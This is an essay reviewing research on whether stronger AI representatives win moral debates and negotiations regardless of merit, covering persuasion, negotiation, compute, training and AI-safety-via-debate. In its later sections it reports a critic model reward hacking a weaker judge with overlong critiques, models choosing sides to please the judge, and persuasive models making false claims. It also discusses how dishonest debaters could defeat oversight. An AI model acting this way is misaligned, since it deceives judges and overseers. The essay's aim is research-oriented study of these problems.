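A discussion can change moral judgements even when every participant is the same model. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) asked six models to rate, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it is to break a moral rule for the greater good. Each model first rated the dilemmas alone. Two or three copies of it then discussed each dilemma for six rounds, trying to agree, and each copy gave a final rating in private.

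The groups were more accepting than single models of directly harming one person to save others, such as by pushing him to his death. In these personal dilemmas, being in a group multiplied the odds of a higher acceptability rating by about 1.8. Ratings did not change significantly in impersonal dilemmas, such as those where someone flips a switch. All six models shifted in the same direction. Gemma 3 shifted most, and GPT-4.1 shifted significantly only in groups of three.

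One transcript shows how this can happen. Two copies of a model discuss a case in which an enemy doctor will kill one of a parent's two children if the parent chooses which, and both if the parent refuses. The copies first rate how acceptable it is to choose at 2 and 3. Each praises the other's last message, repeats most of it and adds some sympathy for the parent, and the ratings rise until both give 6. One then gives a 7 in private. The copies had mentioned the most relevant facts, the coercion and the chance to save one child, in their first two messages. Most of the later increase followed further agreement rather than new considerations.

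Discussion makes groups of people more utilitarian too, so the shift alone isn't proof of error. Keshmirian and colleagues cite research that traces the human shift to greater attention to consequences, and they argue that other mechanisms drive the shift in models. Their evidence for this is hard to interpret. They report that, overall, groups of models cared more impartially about everyone's welfare, but their estimates for individual models show less impartial concern in five of the six. The same five became more willing to accept harm as a means to a good end.

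In a moral parliament, a debate between equally capable delegates could still favour one theory. If discussion makes models more willing to sacrifice one person to save several, the utilitarian delegate has an advantage unrelated to its skill. But Keshmirian and colleagues did not assign moral theories to their agents, so a deontologist's agent with firm instructions might resist this shift.

### Do agents stick to the theory they represent?

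In the hospital negotiations of *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, one agent consulted a text on one of six ethical frameworks, such as Mill's *Utilitarianism* or Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. The other was either unguided or instructed to favour certain demographic groups. The researchers ran 600 three-round debates over 50 groups of eight patients, and each agent submitted its own final allocation.

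The researchers then scored the allocations by the standards of different frameworks. The table gives the guided agent's scores when it negotiated with the unguided one, for the five frameworks whose scores the paper reports. The utilitarian score multiplies each patient's chance of survival by the share of their needs met, then adds up the results. The Rawlsian score is the share of needs met for the worst-served patient. The last column measures inequality in nursing hours, which egalitarians want to keep low.

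| Framework the agent consulted | Utilitarian score | Rawlsian score | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 5.170 | 0.504 | 0.268 |
| Rawlsian | 4.938 | 0.668 | 0.302 |
| Egalitarian | 5.107 | 0.673 | 0.264 |
| Prioritarian (benefits to the worse-off count more) | 5.541 | 0.743 | 0.227 |
| Care ethics (dependency and relationships matter most) | 5.395 | 0.703 | 0.131 |

The utilitarian agent did worse by the utilitarian standard than the prioritarian and care-ethics agents did. The Rawlsian agent came fourth out of five by its own standard. The researchers conclude that agents do not consistently pursue the framework they are given, and they suspect that the models lean towards prioritarianism whichever framework they are given.

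The scoring could explain part of this result. It counts a need as met if the patient receives any amount of the resource, so an agent that gives everyone a little does well on every measure, including the utilitarian one, and loses points if it concentrates resources on the patients most likely to survive.

The guidance may also have been poor. In the one debate the paper describes in detail, the utilitarian agent's document searches included the terms "relational care" and "worst-off protection", which belong to rival theories. By the second round, that agent had also adopted its unguided opponent's plan for the intensive care beds and the ventilator. The two agents then allocated 50 and 53 units of a medicine when the hospital had only 45.

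A biased opponent also had some influence. The Rawlsian agent's score by its own standard was 0.668 against the unguided agent but 0.593 against the biased one. It moved only part of the way toward the biased agent's own allocation, which scored 0.061.

Other evidence suggests that some theories are harder for models to represent than others. *MoReBench* (2025) tested how well models reason within five moral theories when told which one to use, and found that performance differed significantly between theories. The gap between models was especially wide for virtue ethics and Gauthier's contractarianism. In a moral parliament, the success of a delegate for Gauthier's view could therefore depend unusually heavily on which model represented it.

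A model's own opinions can matter too. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) used 300 contested questions, most of them moral, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge and four stronger models as debaters. The debaters were more persuasive when they defended the side that matched their prior beliefs. Persuasive skill and merit may therefore not be independent, because a model's beliefs may partly reflect which view has the better reasons.

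### The missing experiment

To find out how much capability matters, researchers would have to vary it separately from the moral view. They could have two models, one clearly stronger, debate two moral views and then swap sides. They could also have each model debate a copy of itself. If the stronger model won whichever view it defended, capability would be deciding the outcome. If the same view won whichever model defended it, the view itself, or the models' shared sympathy for it, would matter more.

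None of the experiments above does this, and possibly no published experiment does. Huang and colleagues came closest, but their persuader always had to oppose the listener's choice, so the view it defended depended on the listener. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) uses fifteen agents of very different strength, and one side makes its request under one of two moral framings, but the study measures how much money the other side concedes. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) studies moral arguments over several turns, but it varies the models' personas.

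Comparing two models would not be enough, because models differ in how readily they change position as well as in ability. If the stronger model rarely changed position, like GPT-4.1 in synchronous debate, its wins would look like the effect of ability. Researchers would need several models at each level of ability, and they would have to vary which model speaks first.

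## Which advantages matter: persuasion, context length, compute or training?

Researchers know a lot about how AI models persuade people and a fair amount about how training changes the way models argue. They know much less about how much extra compute or a longer context helps in a negotiation. These advantages also overlap, since a model's persuasiveness depends heavily on its training. An advantage with one audience may disappear with another, so a representative that sways people may have little effect on other AI agents.

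### Persuading people

If people decide a moral question after listening to AI representatives, the more persuasive representative can win votes without having the better case. The best evidence comes from politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a fixed political position from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation with one of 19 models that argued for it. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

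The models were most persuasive when instructed to provide facts and evidence. This moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, worked significantly worse than the plain instruction. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than one point.

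But the most persuasive models also became less accurate when they focused on facts. When told to provide information, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors seem to be a by-product of making as many claims as possible, not the reason people were persuaded. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up facts, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

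This kind of persuasion could favour some moral views over others. A utilitarian's representative can cite dozens of figures on a policy's welfare effects, while a deontologist's may have one important point, that the policy breaks a promise, and repeating it adds no information. The experiments did not test this, since they compared instructions and models, not moral theories.

A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The AI models still moved opinions by 4.6 points more. After coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, the debaters were still 4.1 points behind.

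The AI's advantage came largely from volume. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with the coached debaters. Across the groups of speakers, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. The share of a speaker's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether listeners thought the speaker had made things up.

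The effect on a decision could be large if people vote straight after the debate. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group. But five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders.

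These results apply most where some people send an AI representative and others speak for themselves. Two AI representatives probably differ less in persuasiveness. In one of the 2025 experiments, the newer GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and Grok 3 by 9.1. Each participant heard only one side. If two fluent agents argued in front of the same people, much of their persuasive effect might cancel out, or the audience might lose track of so many claims.

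### Persuading other agents

When representatives negotiate only with each other, being persuasive seems to matter less than resisting persuasion. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* reports a tournament in which one agent, the holder, had $100 and instructions to keep as much as possible. The other, the requester, tried to raise money for a cause. Each of fifteen agents played both roles against every other agent, for 1,049 games in all.

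The holder's identity explained 47% of the variance in how much money changed hands, and the requester's identity explained 2%. Five unusual agents account for part of this difference. Three holders gave away almost nothing, and two agents that the researchers had fine-tuned were very easy to exploit. Without them, the figures were 22% and 4%.

The choice of requester still mattered, even though it accounted for only 2% of the variance. The average outcome ranged across 25 percentage points of the endowment between requesters and 84 points between the holders they asked, so a requester's real effect can look small beside the differences between holders. This may also be why the results seem so different from those of Hackenburg and colleagues, who measured how far speakers moved people on average, not how much the listeners differed.

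The researchers also varied the moral appeal. Half the requests were for one identifiable person and half were for a group in a humanitarian crisis. The requesters wrote noticeably different messages in the two cases, but they raised 20% of the money for individuals and 22% for groups, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The holder's first reply predicted the outcome far better. Holders that usually refused the opening request lost less overall. Holders whose first concession was $5 or less eventually gave everything away in 4% of games, compared with 80% when the first concession was between $25 and $50. Skill at asking did not predict skill at refusing. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, was one of the stronger requesters but gave away 30% of its money as a holder.

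In a moral negotiation, every representative is both a requester and a holder, because it asks the others to accept its view while they ask it to accept theirs. A persuasive representative could still lose if it gives way easily. This fits the debates over moral dilemmas, where models differed more in how readily they changed their positions than in how well they persuaded others.

But the game makes refusal unusually attractive. A holder gets its best result, keeping its $100, by saying no to everything, whereas a moral representative that refuses every compromise may leave both sides with a bad fallback. The requesters also had nothing to offer in return and no evidence to supply. A representative with a good trade to propose, or a relevant fact the other side has missed, might have much more influence.

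### Context length

Context length could matter in any long negotiation. Suppose a deontologist's agent accepts early on that a hospital may take a ventilator from a patient with almost no chance of surviving. Twenty rounds later, it opposes another policy, arguing that doctors may never withdraw treatment from one patient to help another. The opponent can quote the earlier concession and ask what the difference is only if it still has the early rounds in its context.

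Pointing out a contradiction is a fair way to win an argument, but if only one agent has a complete record of the negotiation, only that agent can reliably find the other's contradictions. The agent with less context also can't check a false claim about what it agreed to earlier.

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* gives a sense of how quickly a record can grow. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), the instructions took up about 2,500 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text, and each round of bargaining added about 1,100. After $t$ rounds, the record contained roughly

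$$L_t = 2500 + 1100\,t$$

tokens, so a context window of 16,000 tokens was full after about 12 rounds. A window ten times that size would last for more than 140 rounds of the same kind, but moral arguments that quote long documents would fill it sooner.

The researchers trained their agents with a slightly smaller limit, and a negotiation that exceeded it ended without a deal. This happened in about 3% of negotiations at first and became less common as the model learned to finish sooner. If only one side had such a limit, that side would be like the less patient party in Rubinstein's model.

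An experiment that isolates the advantage of a longer context would have two copies of the same model negotiate, with only one able to use the whole record. Such an experiment is hard to find, and the closest evidence, from tasks other than negotiation, is mixed. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) limited models to the most recent part of the record in a 188-trial learning task, and most did worse with a smaller window. But *TIDE* (2026) found that agents gained little from remembering more than about five recent turns, and that memory made several models worse at a puzzle requiring careful reasoning. *Memory Makes the Difference* (2026) similarly found that irrelevant memories distracted conversational agents from useful ones.

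Agents may also fail to learn from a record even when they can use all of it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash negotiate a sale 20 times in a row, with access to the history of earlier rounds. In most cases, an agent earned about as much in the last five negotiations as in the first five. This resembles the car sales in which agents correctly identified the other side's priorities but failed to exploit them. A longer record probably helps only an agent that knows what to look for.

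### Compute

An agent with more compute can consider more replies and work out where each might lead. It might notice that conceding a minor point now will make its next demand look inconsistent, or find a compromise that an agent with less compute would miss.

Liu and colleagues tested one way to use compute for this purpose. Before each message, the agent drafts five replies, each based on a different strategy. A separate model imitates the opponent, based on its past behaviour, so the agent can simulate the rest of the negotiation after each draft. The agent then sends the reply that led to the best simulated result. In a ten-turn negotiation, an agent that moves second could generate up to 40 simulated messages before sending its first real one.

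The tests used two games. In one, a buyer with a budget of 63 bargained with a seller whose costs were 43. In the other, two agents exchanged resources that they valued differently. Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 all earned more with opponent simulation, in both roles of both games.

Thinking for longer was much less reliable. It improved the average result over an ordinary reply in four of the eight cases and worsened it in the other four, although three of the losses were smaller than the reported margin of error. Opponent simulation did better on average in all eight cases. When the researchers asked the agent to imagine the whole negotiation in a single long answer, instead of consulting a separate imitator, it usually earned less. So the benefit depended on how the agent used its compute, which may explain why neither Zhang and colleagues nor Liang and Xu found a reliable gain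 in bargaining from extra reasoning.

A simulation is only as good as its imitation of the opponent. Suppose that, at each of the opponent's remaining turns $k$, the imitator's probability for any set of possible replies differs from the opponent's by at most $\varepsilon_k$. If payoffs range from 0 to 1, Liu and colleagues prove that the agent's estimate of its payoff, $\hat V$, differs from the true value $V$ by

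$$|\hat V - V| \le \sum_k \varepsilon_k$$

With four opponent turns left and an error of 0.05 at each, the estimate is off by at most 0.2, or 4 units in a sale with 20 units of surplus.

It is unclear how well simulation would work in a negotiation about ethics. A delegate that sticks closely to a published theory might be easier to predict than a seller who may be bluffing. But an agent must also score each simulated outcome. In a sale, it only has to look at the price. In a negotiation about ethics, a utilitarian delegate could estimate each deal's effect on welfare, but a delegate for virtue ethics would find it harder to put a number on a compromise. The same amount of compute might therefore help one theory more than another.

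Extra compute for one side doesn't have to hurt the other. In the resource exchange, the two agents' combined gains were highest when both used opponent simulation. A capability gap would matter most when only one side has enough compute to run the simulations, especially in a long series of negotiations where that side can study the other's habits.

### Training

Training can change how well a representative argues, how firmly it resists and which views it is willing to defend. It can also make up for a large difference in model size. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that using ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training would make it about 1.6 points more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart.

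The researchers also trained a second model on tens of thousands of conversations to predict which reply would be most persuasive. When this model picked from at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, a small version of Llama improved from about 6 points to 9 and matched a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Part of this gain came from generating extra candidates, so it required more compute as well as more training. Still, a client who can't afford the largest model might be able to buy a persuasive representative this way.

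Training a model to persuade can make it worse at refusing. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* describes a small Qwen model fine-tuned on 8,000 conversations in which the assistant always did the persuading and almost never refused anything. When it held the money, the model then gave away 84% of it, up from 12% before the training. In the same study, after an even smaller model was trained on examples of successful refusals, its losses fell from 95% to 1%.

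The researchers then played trained and untrained versions of this smaller model against each other. Against an untrained holder, the untrained requester got 91% of the money and the trained one got 99%. Against a trained holder, the untrained requester got 0% and the trained one got 2%. Persuasion training alone would have gained a client almost nothing against an opponent trained to refuse, although that opponent might also have refused a reasonable request.

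### One trained agent in a group

A single well-trained agent can also change what a whole group decides. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied teams of five agents that chose between cooperating with another team and defecting to exploit it. Each team gains 3 points if both cooperate and loses 3 if both defect. If only one defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. In every round, team members speak in turn and then decide by majority vote.

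Teams of unmodified Qwen models cooperated in 24.8% of rounds. Cooperation rose to 62.2% when one agent in the team was a copy fine-tuned on persuasive arguments for cooperation, written by a larger model called Kimi K2. Kimi K2 itself had less influence when it took that agent's place, even with instructions to promote cooperation, so the small model's training mattered more than the larger model's general ability. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than the fine-tuned agent, but only when instructed to promote cooperation.

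The arguments made a difference, since cooperation fell to 38% when the fine-tuned agent could announce its choice but not give reasons. But the cooperative training may not explain the entire rise, because adding a copy fine-tuned on unrelated reasoning problems to a team also raised cooperation, to 41%. Adding more of these copies did not help, whereas adding more cooperative agents eventually raised the rate above 95%.

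Hsing and colleagues then trained an agent to argue for defection. In a team of Llama models, it lowered cooperation from 62% to 13%. Similar training methods had therefore moved groups in opposite directions under the same payoffs. This supports the objection that a group can adopt a conclusion because one member learned to argue for it well. However, the training also changed that member's goal, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of skill.

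The setting may also have mattered. In teams of ten or more whose members all heard each other, a single cooperative agent brought cooperation to 98–100%. In a simulation where agents traded in pairs, the trained agents had little effect on how untrained agents treated each other until half the population was trained. A moral parliament that debates in the open is more like the teams, so one well-trained delegate might influence many others. But the team members shared a payoff and had no moral theory to defend, which probably made them easier to win over than delegates would be.

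### Views that models argue less well

A model's ordinary training may suit it to represent some views better than others, even if nobody trains it to negotiate. If a moral tradition appears mainly in languages or texts that are rare in the training data, the model may know only a simplified version of it. A representative for Confucian ethics might then repeat a few well-known sayings while its opponent draws on decades of detailed academic debate. Safety training could also make a model reluctant to argue forcefully for a view that sounds harmful, such as egoism, or to defend an unpopular religious rule without caveats.

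Two results already mentioned fit this picture. In MoReBench, models reasoned better within some moral theories than others, and models debating contested questions were more persuasive when they agreed with the side they defended. But neither result shows whether thin data, safety training or something else was the cause. The results also cover only a small part of the world's moral traditions.

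The experiments on cooperation show that models can start with different leanings. Without any special training or trained teammates, Llama teams cooperated in 62% to 70% of rounds, depending on the story that framed the choice. Mistral teams cooperated in 36% to 46%, and Qwen teams in about 25%. A designer who uses one of these models for every delegate therefore sets where the debate starts.

Training may even override an agent's instructions. In the trading simulation, Hsing and colleagues gave two populations of agents the same instructions to be selfish and exploitative. The agents that had previously learned to argue for cooperation completed 91.5% of their trades, compared with 21.6% for the untrained agents. If the training did override the instructions, that would be a serious fault in an agent representing an egoist. But trading also kept the agents alive, so the trained agents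 may just have been better at looking after themselves.

Developers could also choose which views their models defend. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that this would let a developer tilt a contest even when both sides have equal access to the best models. They raise it as a possibility and did not measure it.

### Ranking the evidence

Of the four advantages, training has the strongest evidence. Researchers have changed it deliberately and observed effects on human listeners, on groups of agents and on a single agent's ability to refuse. Persuasiveness comes second. The evidence that it changes people's minds is excellent, and it would rank first if people always had the final vote, but it seems to have much less influence between agents with firm instructions to resist.

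Compute ranks third because opponent simulation helped consistently but only in two simple games, and longer reasoning alone has not reliably produced better terms. Context length ranks last because the evidence comes mostly from other tasks, where more memory sometimes made agents perform worse, though a complete record could plausibly help in a long moral argument.

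## Does the better moral argument win anyway?

In several experiments, debaters had an advantage when they defended a true claim. But a much stronger opponent could cancel that advantage, and nobody seems to have measured its size on moral questions. More capable agents may also understand ethics better, in which case they deserve some extra influence. However, an AI representative argues for the view its client gave it, so its success is poor evidence of how well it understands ethics.

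### Why refuting a lie might be easier than telling one

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides who wins. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that whether this is true in any particular setting is an empirical question.

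In their example, two agents, Alice and Bob, debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to think of the passport herself, because each agent has a reason to mention whatever the other left out.

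A mathematical example shows how a debate can expose a lie. Suppose Alice says how many prime numbers there are below a billion, and the judge can only check one number at a time. Bob asks Alice for her count in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong too, and Bob picks that half. They keep halving the range this way, and after about 30 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge checks. Irving and colleagues prove that, with optimal play, debates of this kind let a judge with limited computing power settle any problem in PSPACE, a very large class of problems.

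But Bob has to be good enough to pick the right half each time. Irving and colleagues would train the agents through self-play, so each would face an equally strong opponent. They hope honesty is then the best strategy. Their argument doesn't imply that an honest agent can beat a much stronger liar.

A later theoretical result allows for debaters with unequal computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes protocols in which the honest debater can win with a polynomial number of simulation steps, even if the dishonest one can use exponentially many. For a problem of size 50, that could mean 2,500 steps against about a quadrillion. So extra compute need not help the dishonest debater when a dispute can be broken into steps that someone can check.

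### Debates with known answers

The best-known experiment, now more than two years old, comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Judges answered questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. For three rounds, one debater argued for the correct answer and the other for a tempting wrong one. Software marked which of their quotations appeared in the story.

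AI judges chose correctly 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without help. When a single model argued for one answer, right or wrong, AI judges chose correctly 54% of the time and human judges 78%.

These debates were between copies of the same model. In a separate tournament, Khan and colleagues had 20 debaters of different strengths argue against each other. They gave each debater two Elo ratings, the skill measure used in chess, one for defending correct answers and one for defending incorrect answers. Debaters were generally stronger when defending the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for more persuasive debaters.

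Human judges still sometimes chose the wrong answer, most often because the debater defending the right one had made a weak case, usually by choosing poor quotations.

More recent results are less encouraging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology, such as the history of supersonic passenger aircraft. The researchers chose the topics so that about half the judges would start with a false belief. Human judges improved from 41% to 58% correct after reading a debate, but hearing from only one side did not help them.

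Debate helped some AI judges and not others. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also had panels of AI judges discuss the debates. In panels made up of copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than incorrect ones. The pattern reversed in panels of different models, so conformity among copies may explain it better than any general appeal of false claims.

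### When the better view has the weaker agent

The accuracy figures above don't show what happens when the stronger agent is on the wrong side. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied differences in ability between the judge and the debaters, rather than between opposing debaters. On questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading judges. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that some perspectives may be easier to argue for, whether or not they are true.

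Khan and colleagues' two ratings make it possible to work out what a skill gap would do. Let $E^C$ be a debater's rating when it defends correct answers, and $E^I$ its rating when it defends incorrect ones. If the weaker agent $W$ has the correct answer and the stronger agent $S$ has the incorrect one, the weaker agent wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E^I_S - E^C_W)/400}}$$

When both debaters are copies of one model, the difference between $E^C$ and $E^I$ is the truth advantage. Khan and colleagues' AI judges were 76% accurate, which corresponds to an advantage of about 200 points. Carro and colleagues' human judges were 58% accurate, which corresponds to about 50 points. The table shows what would happen if the opponent had a better model, assuming the truth advantage stays the same.

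| Opponent's lead in skill | Chance that the correct side wins with a truth advantage of 50 | Chance with a truth advantage of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 57% | 76% |
| 100 points | 43% | 64% |
| 200 points | 30% | 50% |
| 300 points | 19% | 36% |

In every row, each agent does better with the correct answer than with the incorrect one, so the truth advantage is real. But when the opponent's lead is larger than that advantage, the correct side usually loses.

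Skill gaps of this size do occur. In the debates on contested questions in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, OpenAI's o3 had a rating of about 111 and Claude Sonnet 4 about 13. A 98-point lead would outweigh the smaller truth advantage in the table but not the larger one. This comparison is rough, since the ratings come from different judges and questions. The table may also be too pessimistic, because Khan and colleagues found that the truth advantage grows with skill.

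Average accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose the truth advantage is 200 points, the skill gap is 300, and each agent is equally likely to get the correct answer. The stronger agent wins 95% of the time when it is right and 64% when it is wrong, so the judge is right in about 65% of debates. But someone with the correct view and the weaker agent still loses 64% of the time.

How much a win should persuade the judge also depends on which agent wins. If she was undecided before the debate, her confidence in the winning side should rise to only 60% if the stronger agent wins, but to 87% if the weaker agent wins, because the weaker agent would be very unlikely to win if its side were wrong.

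A debater that is good at exploiting the judge can win regardless of the truth. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write solutions to maths problems and to criticise them, with a weaker model as the judge. In early runs, the critiques kept getting longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long answers. The model could solve nearly two thirds of these problems before training, so the critic presumably beat many correct solutions.

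Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words. The judge then stayed reliable for much longer than when it saw only the solutions. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when it trained without a critic and 77.3% with an answer key. But the researchers warn that the limit also prevents the critic from making more nuanced points, which could be a serious drawback in a debate about ethics.

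### Arguments that are too complex to check

A false argument can also survive because nobody can find the mistake in it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes how a debater could break a claim into many smaller claims, only one of them false, so that neither side can feasibly find the false one. The paper illustrates this with the fact that testing whether a number is prime is easier than finding its factors. Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime because none of a long list of ranges contains a factor. If a quick test shows that the number isn't prime, she must be wrong about at least one range, but Bob may have no practical way to find out which.

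The proposed solution is for Bob to estimate how likely each smaller claim is to be true, so he doesn't have to find the false one. If Alice can't tell which claim is false either, she can't exploit his uncertainty about any particular one. This protection seems weaker if Alice is more capable than Bob, since she might find the error when he can't.

Moral philosophy has arguments with a similar structure. Derek Parfit showed that a few premises that each seem hard to deny appear to imply that a vast population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of very happy people. Most people reject that conclusion, but philosophers still disagree about which premise to give up. A skilled agent could defend the conclusion by challenging its opponent to name the false premise. A weaker opponent might reject a premise that is easy to defend, and so lose the argument even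 if the conclusion is false.

### Moral questions have no answer key

Researchers could measure the truth advantage in the experiments on stories, science and maths because they already knew the answers. When a judge sides with a utilitarian against a deontologist, there is no agreed answer to check her decision against, so researchers can measure how often each representative wins but not how often the better view does.

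Debates about stories also gave the judges something to check. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations and left only the arguments, the judges' accuracy fell, because the debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. In a moral debate, debaters should be able to help the judge check facts, such as how many patients a policy would save, and spot contradictions. But two sides can agree on all the facts, each be consistent, and still disagree about whether killing one person to save five is wrong. Breaking that question into smaller ones then leads to another moral judgement, on which the judge may follow her own opinion.

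*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* includes a swap test on 145 questions, in which the models switched sides. The debates about Reddit posts had no such test. On average, 84.5% of the verdicts on a question favoured the same side, whichever models were debating and whichever side each argued. It is hard to tell whether that side had the better argument or the judge already agreed with it.

This could mean that the better view usually wins whoever represents it, but the researchers suspect the judge was largely following its existing beliefs. They had no answer key to check whether the side it preferred was correct, and without that check, a judge that recognises good moral arguments can look the same as one with firm prejudices.

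A debater can also be wrong without lying. Irving and colleagues' claim is about a debater who says something it could know to be false. But a representative of a mistaken moral theory may have no fact to conceal, and a model that believed the theory could defend it sincerely. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* points out that a debater convinced of a wrong answer might argue for it as well as its opponent argues for the right one.

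### Do more capable agents see moral reasons better?

An optimist could agree that stronger agents win more often and argue that they should win. A person who reasons carefully and notices contradictions is usually a better guide to a hard moral question than someone who doesn't. If the same is true of AI systems, a capable agent may owe some of its influence to moral insight. This would challenge the premise that a representative's skill is independent of its view's merit.

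Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that people should eventually let AI systems make most high-stakes decisions. Bentham's Bulldog expects future systems to be more virtuous, more intelligent and much faster than people, and wants them to reconsider their values in response to moral arguments instead of permanently adopting the values that people hold today.

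The essay gives an example from population ethics. On one theory, adding any happy life makes the world better, while on another, only adding lives above a certain level of welfare does. The best possible world on one theory could be far from ideal, or even bad, on the other. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that people would resolve such questions on their own, or would act on the right answers if they learned them.

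Some writers go further and suggest that morality may be convergent: agents with reasonable starting values and enough skill at moral reflection would reach much the same views. An agent's capability would then be useful evidence for its moral views, at least if it included that skill. But agreement between today's models would be weak evidence of convergence, because they learn from many of the same texts and their developers often train them towards similar values.

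Moral insight is also different from skill at winning arguments. In Plato's *Gorgias*, the orator Gorgias boasts that he has persuaded patients to take their medicine when his brother, a doctor, could not. He adds that he could persuade a crowd to choose an orator as its doctor over someone trained in medicine. His skill helps patients when he argues for a doctor's sound advice, but it would work just as well for bad advice.

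Bentham's Bulldog does not treat general intelligence as sufficient either. Before people hand over important decisions to AI systems, Bentham's Bulldog wants evidence that the systems have coherent preferences, can change their minds and are not secretly pursuing other goals, and also suggests asking professional philosophers whether the systems are better at philosophy than the best humans. Success in negotiation is not one of the criteria. If there are no moral facts, Bentham's Bulldog recommends that AI follow a parliament of the moral theories that people would accept after ideal reflection. Each theory's weight would depend on how many people would hold it, not on how well it is represented.

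The argument is even weaker for AI representatives, because they don't choose which view to defend. Suppose a very capable model understands that the deontologist has the better case, but its client has hired it to represent utilitarianism. It will use its abilities to argue for utilitarianism, and its understanding may even help it hide the weaknesses in the utilitarian case.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* shows this separation. The strongest model, o3, had to argue both sides of each question and still won more than 70% of the time on average, so insight into which side was right can't explain its lead. The models were more persuasive when they argued for the side they believed, which gives the optimist some support. But when another model compared individual arguments, it rated those that went against the debaters' own beliefs as clearer and more relevant.

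Letting the models choose a side might not reveal their beliefs either, because they may choose the position more likely to win. When the researchers told them that the judge's outlook conflicted with their own, the models often chose the side that suited the judge. They rarely switched sides when they had no information about the judge.

If a model does have moral insight, people could benefit from it by asking for the model's own assessment when it isn't negotiating for a client. They should also give every side access to that assessment. In an unequal negotiation, most of the benefit goes instead to the client with the strongest agent.

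### How to find the crossover

The crossover is the skill gap at which the weaker agent's advantage from having the better view disappears. To find it, researchers should first run swap tests between unequal models on questions with known answers. They should report separately what happens when the weaker model has the correct answer, while gradually making its opponent stronger. In terms of Khan and colleagues' ratings, the crossover comes where

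$$E^C_W = E^I_S$$

because the weaker agent then wins half the time. Its position will depend on the judge and the subject, and researchers should give both agents the same word limit so that the result does not just measure verbosity.

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) offers another measure, which compares how strongly a judge believes a truthful agent and a lying one instead of counting wins and losses. If the judge believes the truthful agent with probability 0.8 and the liar with probability 0.6, the score is $\ln 0.8 - \ln 0.6$, or about 0.29. If researchers used a weak model as the truthful agent and a strong one as the liar, the score would reach zero at the crossover, where the judge believes both equally, and become negative beyond it.

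Researchers studying moral debates need a substitute for an answer key. They could use questions that almost everyone answers the same way, such as whether slavery is wrong, but judges would probably know the answer before the debate began. Huang and colleagues found that models are hard to persuade when the right choice is clear, which suggests that such a test would exaggerate the advantage of arguing for the right answer.

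It would be more useful to plant known mistakes in otherwise reasonable moral arguments, such as a false statistic, a word that changes meaning halfway through, or a principle that contradicts an earlier concession. A researcher could then test whether a weaker agent can get the judge to see the mistake while a stronger agent defends it. The truth advantage would probably be smaller in disputes where both sides reason correctly from different moral starting points, because the weaker agent would have no mistake to expose.

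## Can the representatives be made equal?

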